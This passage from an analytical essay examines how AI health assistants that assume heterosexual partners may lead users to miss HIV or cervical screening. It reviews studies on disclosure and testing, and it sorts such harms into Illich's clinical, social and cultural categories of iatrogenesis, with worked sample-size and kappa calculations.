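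This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of which partner models assume by default, but it may not carry over to health advice. A model writing a love story has to invent a partner, but one answering a question about infections can just say "your partner". The remedy would also differ, because each health answer has to work for the person who asked, whatever the average over many answers. A model that wrote 5% of its love stories about same-sex couples would reflect its training data fairly well. If it assumed a male partner in 5% of its answers about infections, a gay man would still get the wrong answer 19 times out of 20.

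One example from Chang and colleagues is closer to the opening case. A man seeks care 24 hours after sex without a condom with a woman. Some answers assumed that he had only female partners, which left gaps in the preventive care they recommended. If he also has sex with men, he might benefit from doxycycline, an antibiotic that can prevent some bacterial infections when taken after sex. The researchers wrote one version of the scenario about a bisexual man and another about a man whose other partners were unspecified, but they don't say in the article which version drew this assumption. Both versions stated that his latest partner was a woman, so there was more reason to assume heterosexuality than in the opening case.

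No model suggested doxycycline, even when a patient's notes mentioned both male and female partners. The American guideline on this use dates from 2024, the year of the test, so the models' training data may have included little about it. Correcting a model's assumption about the user helps only if the model can then give the right recommendation.

The study's design has the same default. For most pairs, Chang and colleagues wrote "women" rather than "heterosexual women" in the comparison prompt, because they took the unmarked group to be heterosexual. This is a natural way to test whether adding a label makes answers worse, but it is less suited to finding out what a model assumes without one, because an answer that treats every unlabelled woman as straight matches what the prompt was meant to represent. The researchers were aware of the problem and listed the assumption that patients aren't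 bisexual among the biases they were looking for.

Callihoo and colleagues included questions with no added identity, but they were not looking for heterosexual assumptions. They recorded whether an answer explicitly mentioned the user's orientation, so an answer that called a woman's former partner "he" without being told the partner's gender would not have counted. They recorded one unprompted assumption, in which ChatGPT replied to a woman as though she had said she was bisexual. She had asked whether the voices in her head would ever stop and whether her medication might be causing them. The researchers published all 450 answers, so someone could now check the answers to the questions with no added identity for assumptions about partners, particularly those about break-ups.

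Roo, a sexual-health chatbot run by the American reproductive health organisation Planned Parenthood, handled about 640,000 sessions in 2023. For *Enhancing LGBTQ+ Inclusivity in an AI-Powered Sexual Health Chatbot*, Liem, Casline and colleagues asked 15 LGBTQ+ teenagers aged 15 to 18 to try Roo and discuss it online for a week. The teenagers found its general information accurate but too shallow for what they called "medium-depth" questions, and wanted more on queer sexual practices and transgender health. They also objected to wording such as "Does it hurt for girls to have sex for the first time?" One said Roo should still understand such questions, because many girls will phrase them that way.

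Between May 2023 and October 2024, Planned Parenthood revised its chatbot Roo, adding 15 answers on transgender health and rewriting its material on sexually transmitted infections to cover more kinds of partners and sexual practices. Liem and colleagues describe this as moving beyond heteronormative assumptions, which suggests that the earlier answers had made them. But the wording they quote is mostly about gender, and comments from 15 volunteers who knew they were there to comment on inclusivity cannot show how common the problem was.

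Roo uses AI to match each question to an answer that Planned Parenthood's staff have already written. Any assumptions in those answers are the staff's, and they can correct one for every user by editing the answer. A model like ChatGPT writes each answer anew, so its developer has no stored answer to edit and must test many answers to see whether a change to the model's instructions worked.

### Testing the default

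None of these studies measured how often an assistant assumes a heterosexual partner when someone asks about sexual health without mentioning their orientation. There may be no published test of this yet, but one would be fairly simple to design.

The researchers would start with ordinary questions, such as a man asking what he should do after sex without a condom. One version would leave out the partner's gender, one would say the partner is a woman, and one would say the partner is a man. In a fourth version, the user would say he is gay but not describe his partner, to separate the effect of the label from the effect of what he did. The questions should also come from women and from people who don't give their own gender. The researchers would need to run each version dozens of times on the assistants people use, in fresh conversations with any memory of earlier chats turned off.

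Clinicians who treat gay and bisexual men would decide beforehand what a good answer to each question should contain. For the man in the example, the list might include an HIV test and the emergency drugs that can prevent HIV infection if he starts them within 72 hours. Scorers would then check each answer against the list without knowing which version of the question it responded to.

Suppose that 95% of answers recommend an HIV test when the partner is a man, 40% when the partner is a woman, and 42% when the user doesn't say. These numbers are invented, but a result like this would be strong evidence of a heterosexual default. A gay man who didn't mention his partner's gender would be 53 percentage points less likely to get the recommendation than one who did. If all three figures were close to 95%, the assistant might still have a heterosexual default, but that default would not keep him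 from learning that he should test.

The scorers should record wording separately from content. An answer can say "your partner" throughout and never mention HIV. Another can wrongly call his partner "she" but recommend every test the man needs, which would do more to protect his health even though it would seem less inclusive.

Doctors and nurses may also assume that their patients are heterosexual, so it would help to ask them the same questions. *AffirmativeAI* (Long, Mei and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar comparison for mental health, in which experienced therapists answer a set of prompts and then review a chatbot's answers to them. It also draws on the idea that therapists should work in an affirming way with every client, without first having to establish who is gay.

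One sentence about HIV testing adds very little reading for a heterosexual man, and he may need the test too. A developer might fairly object to covering every possible user, on the grounds that most men who ask such questions are heterosexual and the answer would be too long to be useful. For longer advice, the assistant could write "if your partner is a man" before the part that applies, or ask about the partner first. Asking keeps the answer short but makes the user choose between disclosing something private and getting advice that may not fit. The test of the assistant could therefore include users who decline to answer, and score what the assistant tells them next.

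## Can the framing of advice keep people from testing or from telling a clinician?

An assumption in an answer affects someone's health only if it changes what that person does. The man in the opening example concludes that advice about HIV is meant for other people, or that sex with men is an unwelcome subject. So he doesn't order a test, or he sees a doctor but doesn't mention anything that would lead the doctor to offer one. HIV can go years without causing obvious symptoms, so he learns of it later than he otherwise would.

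No study seems to have followed users of an AI health assistant through all these steps. A fair amount of evidence exists on the separate steps, but it comes mostly from clinics, leaflets and screening programmes, and it is mostly correlational.

### Deciding that the advice is for someone else

*A Systematic Review of Sexual Minority Women's Experiences of Health Care* (Meads, Hunt and colleagues, 2019) brought together 26 British studies. The women often described leaflets, posters and forms written as if they were heterosexual. One said of material that never mentioned gay relationships that "it didn't feel it could be about me". A couple who wanted a baby received a printout with advice to have sex regularly, which is sound for a man and a woman trying to conceive. The printout probably did little harm, because the couple could see at once that it didn't fit them. The man in the opening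 example is worse off because he can't see from his answer that a part about HIV is missing.

Interviews like these show that people draw such conclusions, but not how many go without care as a result. There are better numbers for cervical screening, which looks for early signs of a cancer that the human papillomavirus (HPV) causes. Women can pass HPV to each other, but many lesbians have believed that they don't need the test. *Lesbians' attitudes and practices of cervical cancer screening* describes women who thought this because they did not have sex with men. It also cites a British survey of 1,066 lesbians, half of whom thought their risk was lower than heterosexual women's. Among these, the women who thought they had no risk at all were more likely never to have attended screening.

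*Barriers to Infectious Disease Care among Lesbians* describes a Seattle study of about 250 women. Nine had been told that they didn't need the test because they were not sexually active with men, eight of them by a physician.

The largest study, *Cervical screening attendance and cervical cancer risk* (Saunders, Massou and colleagues, 2021), used data on 218,674 women in UK Biobank, a research database of British volunteers. Of the 684 women who had only ever had sex with women, 10.5% had never had cervical screening, compared with 1.3% of women who had only had sex with men. A large gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, ethnicity and deprivation. About half of each group had been screened for bowel cancer, so a general reluctance to be screened does not explain the difference.

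Saunders and colleagues suggest that past health messages, which discouraged lesbian and bisexual women from cervical screening, may be partly responsible. The British government began actively promoting screening to these women only in 2009. Other explanations are also plausible. Nurses and doctors often do the test at contraception appointments, which lesbians have less reason to attend, and some women dislike the instrument used. Cervical screening is also the only one of Britain's three cancer screening programmes that takes place in general practice, so bad experiences there could reduce attendance for this test alone.

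More recent surveys found smaller gaps, though they grouped lesbian and bisexual women together. *Sexual Orientation and Cervical Cancer Screening Among Cisgender Women* (Baumann, Matzke and colleagues, 2024) found that 71.1% of lesbian, gay and bisexual women in Chicago were up to date with cervical screening, compared with 77.0% of heterosexual women. In Japan, *Disparities in Cervical and Breast Cancer Screening Among Sexual Minority Women* found rates of 38.7% and 45.6%, respectively.

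These comparisons are all correlational, but they make it plausible that people skip a test they think is meant for others. They are weaker evidence that accurate advice has this effect, because a doctor had told some of these women something false, and others had encountered discouraging messages for years. A single chatbot answer that only omits a fact would probably have a smaller effect.

### Deciding not to mention it

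Framing may also affect disclosure, meaning whether people tell a clinician or an assistant about their sexual orientation or practices. *Sexual orientation disclosure in health care* (Brooks, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 31 studies with 2,442 participants. The most prominent influences on disclosure were whether patients thought their orientation was relevant to their care, how health professionals communicated, and fear of a bad reaction or poor treatment. An assistant's framing could plausibly affect all three, since an answer that never mentions sex between men suggests that it is irrelevant.

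Several smaller studies suggest that language in particular affects disclosure. In *Exploring lesbian, gay, bisexual, and queer (LGBQ) people's experiences with disclosure*, participants agreed that gender-neutral language was key, and one bisexual woman judged her doctor to be unsupportive based on the doctor's words. *A review of lesbian, gay, bisexual, trans and intersex (LGBTI) health* reports that people were more likely to come out when professionals acknowledged their lives and partnerships.

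But a wrong assumption can also lead people to speak up. *Healthcare Experiences of Underrepresented Lesbian and Bisexual Women* found that some African American and Latina participants came out to their doctors to prevent assumptions, while others felt uncomfortable doing so because the doctor had already made one. *Secrets and Their Consequences in Heathcare*, a review, cites a study in which patients were more likely to disclose when the health worker assumed they were heterosexual, possibly because a doctor who asks a man about his wife gives him something to correct, unlike one who never mentions partners. Patients may also be more likely to remember an assumption they corrected.

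Heteronormative framing could therefore encourage or discourage disclosure, perhaps depending on how obvious the assumption is. If an assistant calls the man's partner "she", he has an opportunity to correct it, but he has no such opportunity if the assistant only leaves out HIV.

### From disclosure to a test

Telling a doctor about same-sex behavior seems to make the doctor more likely to offer an HIV test. *Disclosure of Same-Sex Behaviors to Health-care Providers and Uptake of HIV Testing* (Qiao, Zhou and Li, 2018) reviewed 29 studies of men who have sex with men, a term that includes men who do not call themselves gay. The share of men who had told a health worker ranged from 16% to 90% across studies, with a median of 61%. The main reasons for not telling were that the health worker hadn't asked, the men feared stigma or a breach of confidence, or they thought it was irrelevant.

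One of these studies was an online survey of 4,620 American men. Among 20-year-olds, the odds of being offered a test were 19 times as high for men who had told a health worker during the past year that they had sex with men as for those who had not. Among 50-year-olds, they were eight times as high. (The odds are the number of men who got an offer divided by the number who did not.) This doesn't prove that disclosure led to the offer, because a man who comes in for an HIV test is likely to explain why he wants one.

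The link with having a test is weaker, though most of the studies that looked for one found it. In a survey of 307 young migrants in Beijing, 18% of the men whose doctors knew had never had an HIV test, compared with 31% of the others. Among 452 men in New York, however, those who had disclosed were about as likely to have been tested in the past year as those who had not (odds ratio 0.98). In *Same-sex behavior disclosure to health care providers*, men who had told public health specialists were more likely to have had a test, but the association was not statistically significant after adjustment for other differences. Telling a clinician had no significant association with testing even before adjustment.

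Most of these studies were cross-sectional. They asked about disclosure and testing at the same time, so either could have come first. The survey with the 16% disclosure rate, *Disclosure of sexual orientation to health professionals in China*, found that men who had ever had an HIV test had more than three times the odds of having disclosed. Staff at a testing clinic may well have asked these men about their partners, so testing could have prompted the disclosure.

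Men can also get tested without telling their doctor anything. Qiao and colleagues cite a survey in 20 American cities in which 53% of men who had tested in the past year had their latest test in a clinical setting. Almost half had gone elsewhere or tested themselves. This may explain why disclosure is much more strongly associated with being offered a test than with having one.

The results for cervical screening are similar. *Understanding cervical cancer screening among lesbians* (Tracy, Schluterman and Greenberg, 2013) surveyed 1,006 American lesbians. Those who had come out to their primary care doctor had 2.84 times the odds of being screened routinely, after adjustment for factors including education and insurance. Women whose doctor or nurse had recommended the test had about twice the odds, while those who reported more discrimination were no less likely to be screened routinely.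 Among women who were not screened routinely, the main reasons given most often were that no doctor had referred them (17.5%) and that they had no doctor (17.3%). If a recommendation does prompt people to test, an assistant that recommends an HIV test to every user who might need one could provide some of the benefit without users having to come out to it.

### From a missed test to a later diagnosis

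An infection without symptoms goes undiagnosed until someone tests for it, so skipping a test would delay diagnosis, but it is unclear by how long. American guidance recommends that sexually active men who have sex with men test at least once a year. The delay would be at most about a year for a man who follows this guidance and skips one test, but it might be many years for a man who has never tested.

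Men who don't disclose that they have sex with men may depend on a health worker to suggest an HIV test. *Non-disclosed men who have sex with men* compared two groups of men with HIV in Guangyuan, China: 54 who disclosed sex with men only after receiving medical care, and 108 who had reported it themselves. The late disclosers had about ten times the odds of having been diagnosed through a test that a health worker initiated rather than one they sought out. This is another correlation from a small sample, and it doesn't show how long the men had been infected.

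### Experiments on wording

Only an experiment that changes nothing but the framing could show that framing causes any of this. The closest so far is *Determining the Relationship Between People's Explicit and Implicit Preferences* (Boskey, Kant and colleagues, 2026). The researchers showed 454 American adults, all assigned female at birth, two leaflets on polycystic ovary syndrome and two on birth control. In each pair, one leaflet used words like "women" and "girls" and the other used words like "people". The two were otherwise almost identical, and the researchers randomised which came first.

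About 60% of participants either did not notice a difference between the first two leaflets or did not rate them differently. The ratings included whether a leaflet was relevant to "people like me". Only 24% of those who later said they always preferred gendered wording had chosen the gendered leaflet from the first pair. Among people who always wanted inclusive wording, 49% chose the inclusive version.

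This suggests that small changes of wording have little effect on most readers, though they matter more to some. It doesn't resolve the case of the man who did not test, because both leaflets gave the same medical facts, whereas the answer he received left out the fact he needed. Boskey and colleagues measured ratings and preferences, so their results also don't show whether anyone would act differently.

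### Chatbots that raise testing

Chatbots can also encourage people to test. In *Chatbot-Delivered Real-Time Support to Improve HIV Self-Testing Rates*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 531 men in Hong Kong who had sex with men to support from a chatbot on WhatsApp or from a trained person. All the men could order free HIV self-testing kits. Within six months, 81.2% of the chatbot group and 85.7% of the other group had tested themselves. In the six months before the trial, 15.6% of the men had done so. The chatbot met the researchers' standard for being no worse than a person, which allowed a testing rate up to ten percentage points lower. Among the men who tested themselves, 91.2% of the chatbot group received counselling, compared with 62.6% of the other group.

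Every man in the trial could get a free kit and some form of support, so the trial does not show how much of the increase was due to the chatbot. An earlier Hong Kong trial, which Chen and colleagues cite, compared the human-supported service with general promotion of HIV testing. The self-testing rate was 87.9% with the service and 2.3% with general promotion. The kits may account for much of that difference.

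In *The impact of Chatbot-Assisted Self Assessment (CASA)*, Nadarzynski, Knights and colleagues (2024) tested a chatbot that asks about sexual health and then offers a check-up. Before and after the conversation, 548 people in the UK rated their intention to have a check-up within three weeks, on a scale from −3 to +3. The average rose from −0.96 to 0.33, but it fell by about one point among people who had never had sex. The participants seem to have been judging whether screening applied to them, and a heteronormative answer could distort that judgement. The study had no control group, and the researchers did not check whether anyone went for a test.

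People also seem willing to tell chatbots private things. When this chatbot asked about the gender of their sexual partners, only 1% of participants chose "prefer not to say". *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)* (Nadarzynski, Knights and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier survey of 1,287 people in the UK, most of whom were comfortable giving a chatbot sensitive health information, especially anonymously. This is more encouraging than the reluctance that Hobbs and colleagues found among some LGBTQ+ people, but disclosure is much easier when a chatbot asks about partners than when users have to raise the subject themselves.

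Willingness to use a chatbot may also depend on whether people think the topic concerns them. Threats and Gray (2025), in *Acceptability and Use of Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Chatbots*, surveyed 285 lesbian, bisexual and queer women of colour in the United States. Of these women, 80.3% would accept a chatbot to assess their risk of sexually transmitted infections, but only 47.7% would accept one to assess their risk of cervical cancer. The women knew little about preventing cervical cancer, which may partly explain the difference.

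The chatbots in the Hong Kong and UK studies either asked users about their partners or were built for men who have sex with men. The results therefore show what a conversation can achieve when it fits the user, but they do not rule out harm when it doesn't. They also complicate the idea of harm, because a general assistant might answer a gay man as if he were straight and still make him more likely to test than if he had asked nobody. It would then have helped him less than it could have, but not left him worse off.

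### A hypothetical example

In a hypothetical case of harm, one million people ask an assistant about sexual health, and 5% of them are men who have sex with men and don't say so. Without the assistant, 40% of these 50,000 men would have had an HIV test in the following year. After reading answers that assume a female partner, 38% have one. One per cent of the men have undiagnosed HIV, and they are as likely to test as the others.

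| Among the 50,000 men | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Have a test | 20,000 | 19,000 |
| Do not have a test | 30,000 | 31,000 |
| Infections found | 200 | 190 |
| Infections missed | 300 | 310 |

The assistant has prevented 1,000 tests and left ten more men unaware that they have HIV. If every statement in the answers is true, a reviewer could check all 50,000 conversations and find no errors.

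Talking to the men would not identify the ten either. Of the 310 men with missed infections, 300 would have gone without a test anyway. If the assistant did not encourage anyone to test, there is about a 3% chance that any given man among the 310 went untested because of it. A man may not know whether he is one of the ten, because he would have to say what he would have done after reading a different answer, or none.

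The effect shows up only in a comparison of groups. Suppose researchers randomly assign men like these to use the assistant or to manage without it, and want an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 38% at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula for the number of men in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.38 × 0.62) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 9,300

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The terms in the second bracket measure how much testing varies by chance within each group, and 0.02 is the difference to detect. Because the formula divides by the square of that difference, halving it would roughly quadruple the number of men needed. A common correction raises the result to about 9,400, so the researchers would need roughly 9,500 men per group, or 19,000 in all.

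The Hong Kong trial had 531 participants. The testing rate was 4.5 percentage points lower in its chatbot group than in the other group. That difference is more than twice the fall in this example, but it could still have been due to chance.

Recruitment would make the trial larger still. The trial needs men who don't mention having sex with men, and asking them about it beforehand might prompt them to think about HIV. If the researchers recruited ordinary users and asked only at the end, they would need about 190,000 people per group to include 9,500 such men. A trial that counted diagnoses instead of tests would need about 1.5 million of these men per group to distinguish a diagnosis rate of 0.40% from one of 0.38%.

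An assistant with many millions of users could reach some of these numbers, but its developer usually won't know who went on to have a test. Case reports would miss the harm too, because they depend on someone noticing that an answer caused it. Researchers could measure an earlier step much more cheaply by asking men, right after they read an answer, whether they think they should have an HIV test. If the framing cut the share who said yes from 80% to 60%, about 80 men per group would be enough to detect the drop. Researchers would still have to estimate how many of those men would then have gone for a test.

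## How would a harm from accurate advice be sorted into the three categories?

Illich defined his categories as part of an indictment of medicine and left no instructions for sorting individual cases. The five steps below are a reconstruction from his definitions. They are not an established instrument, and nobody seems to have tested them. A coder (the person who sorts the cases) would do the following:

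1. Confirm that every statement in the answer is true. If one is false, the case may be an ordinary error.
2. Write down what the answer assumed and what it left out. It is best to do this before learning what happened to the user, because a bad outcome makes any omission look glaring.
3. Say who lost what, compared with what would otherwise have happened.
4. Trace how the harm reached them. Harm that came through one person's care is clinical, and harm that came through the way a society organises care is social. If people lost their own capacity to cope with suffering, impairment or death, the harm is cultural.
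5. Assign more than one category if the harm took more than one path.

One case can be assigned to several categories because it can contain several kinds of harm. This is consistent with Illich's insistence that cultural iatrogenesis must be "clearly distinguished" from the other two kinds, since he was separating kinds of harm rather than cases.

The comparison with what would otherwise have happened has a precedent in *Medical Nemesis*, which limits the narrow sense of iatrogenic disease to illnesses that "would not have come about" without the recommended treatment. For an assistant, the equivalent comparison is with how the same person would have fared without it, which varies greatly between users. Hobbs and colleagues found that people's use of chatbots depended partly on what other support they had. Some LGBTQ+ participants thought chatbots might be less biased than the people they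 knew offline. Asking an assistant may leave a man much worse off if he could have gone to a good sexual health clinic nearby, but no worse off if his only alternative was a hostile relative, even if the answer is poor.

### The man who did not test

For this man, the first two steps are quick. The answer was true, but it assumed a female partner and left out HIV. If he would otherwise have phoned a clinic, where a nurse would have offered him an HIV test, he lost two years of treatment. If he would otherwise have done nothing, the assistant missed a chance to help him but did not delay his diagnosis.

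If the man would otherwise have phoned the clinic, the assistant's answer led him not to call, and his infection went untreated. This is clinical iatrogenesis, provided that an AI assistant can take the doctor's place in Illich's definition. The assistant did not give him HIV, so only the damage that earlier treatment would have prevented counts.

Teagarden summarises clinical iatrogenesis as harm from "actions taken to restore health or prevent illness", which seems to exclude omissions. The harm here came from what the assistant's answer left out, but giving the man a confident answer was still an action, and he drew a false conclusion from it. An assistant that refused to discuss sex at all would be harder to classify.

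The same assumption might mislead thousands of men, but the harm to each would still be clinical. A contaminated batch of a drug can also poison thousands of patients, and each poisoning is clinical because it happens through that patient's treatment. Social iatrogenesis can affect people who never see a doctor. For example, a city might close its sexual health clinics because most residents now ask an assistant, and a gay man there could miss his test without ever having used the assistant. To assess the harm to him, one would compare his outcome with what it would have been if the city had kept its clinics.

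### Why a norm does not settle the category

The man's answer treats heterosexual sex as normal. Illich often complained about medicine's power to define what is normal, but an exercise of that power may not be enough to make the harm social. In a passage of *Medical Nemesis* headed "Value-free Cure?", he wrote that people often confuse social iatrogenesis with "the diagnostic authority of the healer", which is a similar power.

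Illich was responding to some doctors' defence that medicine always creates illness as a social state, because someone has to decide who counts as sick. He thought this was obviously true. A medicine man does something similar when he tells evil spirits from good ones. But Illich rejected the conclusion that damage from the modern organisation of medicine is simply part of healing, and that lay critics have no business discussing it. He also dismissed the idea that medical categories are free of values because they rest on science, and called the claim of value-free care "malignant nonsense".

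The passage therefore weakens the defence a developer might offer that the answer only reported facts, because the choice of a woman as the default partner was not a medical finding. But a critic can't show that the harm is social just by finding a norm in the answer. All health advice contains norms, including a sentence about how much alcohol is safe. If a norm were enough, every answer would belong in the social category, making it useless for sorting.

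Norms do sometimes matter to social iatrogenesis in Illich's own text. He complained that some industrial societies require a medical label for all deviance, and he counted the labelling of some behaviour as deviant among the forms of social iatrogenesis. Whether a harm is social seems to depend on whether institutions act on the norm. If an employer grants leave only to people whom a doctor certifies as ill, a norm about illness restricts everyone who works there, including those who reject it. No institution enforced the assumption in the man's answer. It harmed him because he relied on an answer that didn't fit him.

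### Is heteronormative framing cultural?

Heteronormative framing might also seem to belong in the cultural category, since assumptions about who has sex with whom are part of a culture. Some of Illich's wording seems to support this. In the third part of *Medical Nemesis*, he wrote that professional medicine has undermined people's ability "to express their own values", and earlier in the book that the health professions destroy people's potential to deal with their "uniqueness" in a personal way. An assistant that answers a gay man as if he were straight might seem to do both.

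But in both places Illich was writing more narrowly about culture as a set of inherited ways to live with suffering, impairment and death. The phrase about values comes between one about facing reality and one about accepting unavoidable pain, decline and death. The remark about uniqueness leads to a description of cultural iatrogenesis as "the paralysis of healthy responses to suffering, impairment, and death". The man in the example missed a fact about HIV and a medical test, but he is no less able to bear illness than he was before.

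The cause of the harm also makes it hard to classify as cultural iatrogenesis, which has to come from medicine. An assistant that assumes a man's partner is a woman is repeating an assumption much older than modern medicine.

The cultural category would require a different kind of loss. In the 1980s, many gay men taught one another about safer sex and nursed friends who were dying of AIDS. If later generations left this teaching and care to AI assistants and no longer knew how to look after a frightened or dying friend, that would be cultural iatrogenesis in Illich's sense, even if the assistants never assumed that anyone was straight.

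### A lesbian and cervical screening

Suppose a lesbian asks whether she needs cervical screening, and the assistant replies that HPV causes nearly all cervical cancers and passes on more easily through sex with men. Both statements are consistent with Public Health England's *Cervical screening for lesbian and bisexual women* (2021). But the assistant omits that, according to the same guidance, women can also pass the virus to each other, and everyone aged 25 to 64 with a cervix should consider screening. It also omits that health workers may describe the risk as extremely low only to women who have never had any sexual activity, and should not refuse even these women a test.

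Women like her do face a real risk. Saunders and colleagues found that ten (1.5%) of the women in UK Biobank who had only ever had sex with women had a history of CIN3, the most severe grade of precancerous change in the cervix, compared with 2.0% of women who had only had sex with men. Part of that difference may be because women who had only had sex with women were less likely to have taken the test that finds these changes.

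What she loses depends on where she lives. According to NHS England's *Your guide to NHS cervical screening*, the health service routinely invites women aged 25 to 64 every five years, and lesbians are still at risk of cervical cancer. In England, she would therefore also get an invitation and a leaflet that could counter the assistant's answer. If she ignores one invitation because of the answer, she should get another five years later, unless she has passed the age limit. In a country without routine invitations, she may depend on a doctor to correct the impression, and some of the American lesbians Tracy and colleagues surveyed had no doctor.

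If she misses a test that would have found a treatable change and the change becomes cancer, the harm is clinical for the same reason as in the man's case.

There may also be a social harm, with a different cause. Some likely reasons for low attendance, such as the link with contraception appointments, lie in how care is organised. Official wording can also matter. *Lesbians' attitudes and practices of cervical cancer screening* describes Australian guidelines that tied the start of screening partly to when a woman became sexually active, which confused some participants. One, who had only ever had one screening test, had wondered all her life whether sex with women counted.

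A rule like this affects women through the screening programme, whether or not they use an assistant, so any harm it does is social. The coder should record the programme as the cause of that harm and the assistant as the cause of this woman's missed test. Otherwise the assistant might be blamed for the whole gap in attendance. The women in UK Biobank joined between 2006 and 2010, long before people could ask a language model about screening.

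### Unasked advice about mental health

A gay man asks about migraines and mentions his boyfriend. The assistant answers his question, then adds that depression is more common among gay men and suggests a mental health assessment. The added statement is true of gay men as a group, but he didn't ask about it and has described no symptoms of depression.

Existing research makes this plausible, though no study cited here tested quite this situation. In one answer that Callihoo and colleagues classed as discriminatory, ChatGPT told a man with chronic pain, "Don't isolate, especially as a gay man", though he had asked about depression. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated their nine-model test with GPT-5 and 500 emergency cases, changing only the patient label. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in 100% of cases, whatever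 the medical details, while GPT-4o had recommended it in about 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

The researchers asked GPT-5 about mental health in every case, so their result doesn't show that it would raise the subject unprompted. An early version of their nine-model study, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), used the same kind of question. It found that patient labels affected recommendations about mental health more than those about urgency, tests or treatment.

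The man with migraines may be only briefly annoyed, and he may benefit if he is depressed. The harm is clinical if he gets treatment he doesn't need, or if the suggestion distracts him from seeking help for his migraines.

Illich's discussion of "preventive stigma" suggests that harm from accurate advice could be classed as social. He called the medicalisation of prevention a major symptom of social iatrogenesis. In his view, a professional's suspicion that someone had a condition could be enough to stigmatise them for life, even if they never had it. He added in a footnote that medicine still publicly evaluates characteristics as essential as self-control or sexuality.

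But a stigma depends on other people knowing about it. Illich's examples include former mental patients and people who have had a heart attack, whom others continue to treat as outsiders. If only the man sees the assistant's suggestion, nobody else has a reason to treat him differently. If the assistant adds a note to his medical record or sends it to his insurer, others may treat him differently because of it, and the social category fits much better. The coder therefore needs to know where the information goes, which may not be clear from the conversation.

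Illich also wrote that diagnosis reduces people's "autonomy for self-definition". He put this in the part of the book on social iatrogenesis, though it sounds like cultural iatrogenesis. His reason seems to be that a diagnosis gives someone a special role and makes them submit to specialists.

### Sending a bereaved user to a professional

Three weeks after her husband's death, a woman tells an assistant that she can't sleep and still lays the table for two. It replies, accurately, that many bereaved people have similar experiences and that a doctor or counsellor can help. She writes again most nights, and every answer ends by recommending a professional. The assistant never mentions her sister, her neighbours or any custom of mourning, so it gives the impression that grief is a matter for experts.

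Illich came close to describing this case. In one of his forms of social iatrogenesis, society treats "suffering, mourning, and healing outside the patient role" as deviance. Like the "on prescription" note in Mexican drugstores, the repeated advice may also make her doubt her own competence.

Even so, a harm belongs in the social category only if it comes about through the way care is organised. Hers does if her friends stop calling because they assume a counsellor is looking after her, or if her employer wants a doctor's letter before giving her more time off. If nothing around her has changed but she now believes she can't grieve without a professional, the harm looks more like cultural iatrogenesis. This category fits her much better than it fits the man who did not test, because she may be losing a way of living with death.

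Illich makes this distinction hard to maintain. He classed a similar belief, that people can't cope with illness without a doctor, as social iatrogenesis. He also thought that much of social iatrogenesis could be explained by a nocebo effect, in which what people expect or believe about a treatment harms them. On this account, even a harm that begins with institutions can work through an individual's beliefs. The coder should probably assign both categories if there is evidence both that the people around the widow now treat her differently and that she is less able to mourn.

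The clinical category may also apply. A developer might make its assistant recommend a professional in every answer to avoid lawsuits, much as Illich thought doctors gave treatments to avoid them. If the widow then gets sleeping pills she doesn't need and suffers side effects, the harm is clinical. The developer's motive alone would not make the harm clinical.

A single recommendation to see a counsellor would probably harm nobody, and it could be the most useful part of the answer for a widow who is thinking of suicide or has no one else to talk to. The possible harm comes from recommending a counsellor every time without suggesting anything else, so the coder would need to see all the conversations.

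### Would two coders agree?

Illich's early readers disagreed about how to classify his own examples, so researchers should check whether different coders would reach the same result. Usually, they have two coders sort the same cases separately and then compare the answers.

The percentage of cases on which raters agree can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance. Illich described a 1934 experiment with 1,000 eleven-year-olds in New York, 61% of whom had already had their tonsils out. Doctors examined the rest and recommended the operation for 45% of them. Other doctors then examined the children the first group had not selected and recommended it for 46%. In a third round, doctors recommended it for a similar share of those who remained. The doctors seem to have followed a usual rate of recommending surgery more than a shared idea of which children needed it. Two doctors who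 each chose 45% of the same children at random would agree on about half of them (0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505).

A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. Suppose two coders each choose the main category for 100 cases, with these invented results:

| | Coder B: clinical | Coder B: social | Coder B: cultural | Total for coder A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: clinical | 45 | 11 | 4 | 60 |
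| Coder A: social | 3 | 13 | 4 | 20 |
| Coder A: cultural | 2 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Total for coder B | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 13 + 12 = 70 cases, or 70%. To estimate how often they would agree by chance, we multiply the shares that the two coders gave to each category and add the results:

0.60 × 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.40

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could have been:

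kappa = (0.70 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Researchers often call 0.5 moderate. That might be good enough to describe broad patterns across many cases, but not to decide what a developer owes one user. The estimate is also rough, because with 100 cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to 0.65. In this example, 24 of the 30 disagreements involve the social category, so its definition would be the first thing to improve.

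A case can belong to several categories, so in a real test the coders should answer yes or no for each category, with a separate kappa calculated for each. This matters most for rare categories, where two coders who nearly always answer no will agree most of the time even if they disagree about the difficult cases.

Callihoo and colleagues reported about 85% agreement before the coders discussed their differences, but did not report a kappa. The team made five yes-or-no judgements about each of 150 sets of answers, and only 55 of the 750 final judgements were yes. Two coders who each said yes at random that often would agree about 86% of the time. The coders may have said yes more often at first, since the team settled unclear cases as no. If each had said yes 15% of the time, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.41. The raw percentage is therefore not enough to judge how reliable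 the coding was.

The coders should also compare their answers at each step of the procedure. If one thinks the man would have phoned a clinic and the other thinks he would have done nothing, they may disagree about whether there was any harm, even if they understand Illich's categories the same way. Evidence about what such men usually do might resolve that disagreement, but better definitions would not.

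## Is there evidence that AI health assistants cause social or cultural iatrogenesis?

There is little direct evidence so far that AI health assistants cause social or cultural iatrogenesis. Many people now ask chatbots about their health, and some skip a doctor's appointment as a result. But social iatrogenesis is damage to health from the way a society organises care, and none of the studies below shows that assistants cause it. The case for cultural iatrogenesis rests almost entirely on argument.

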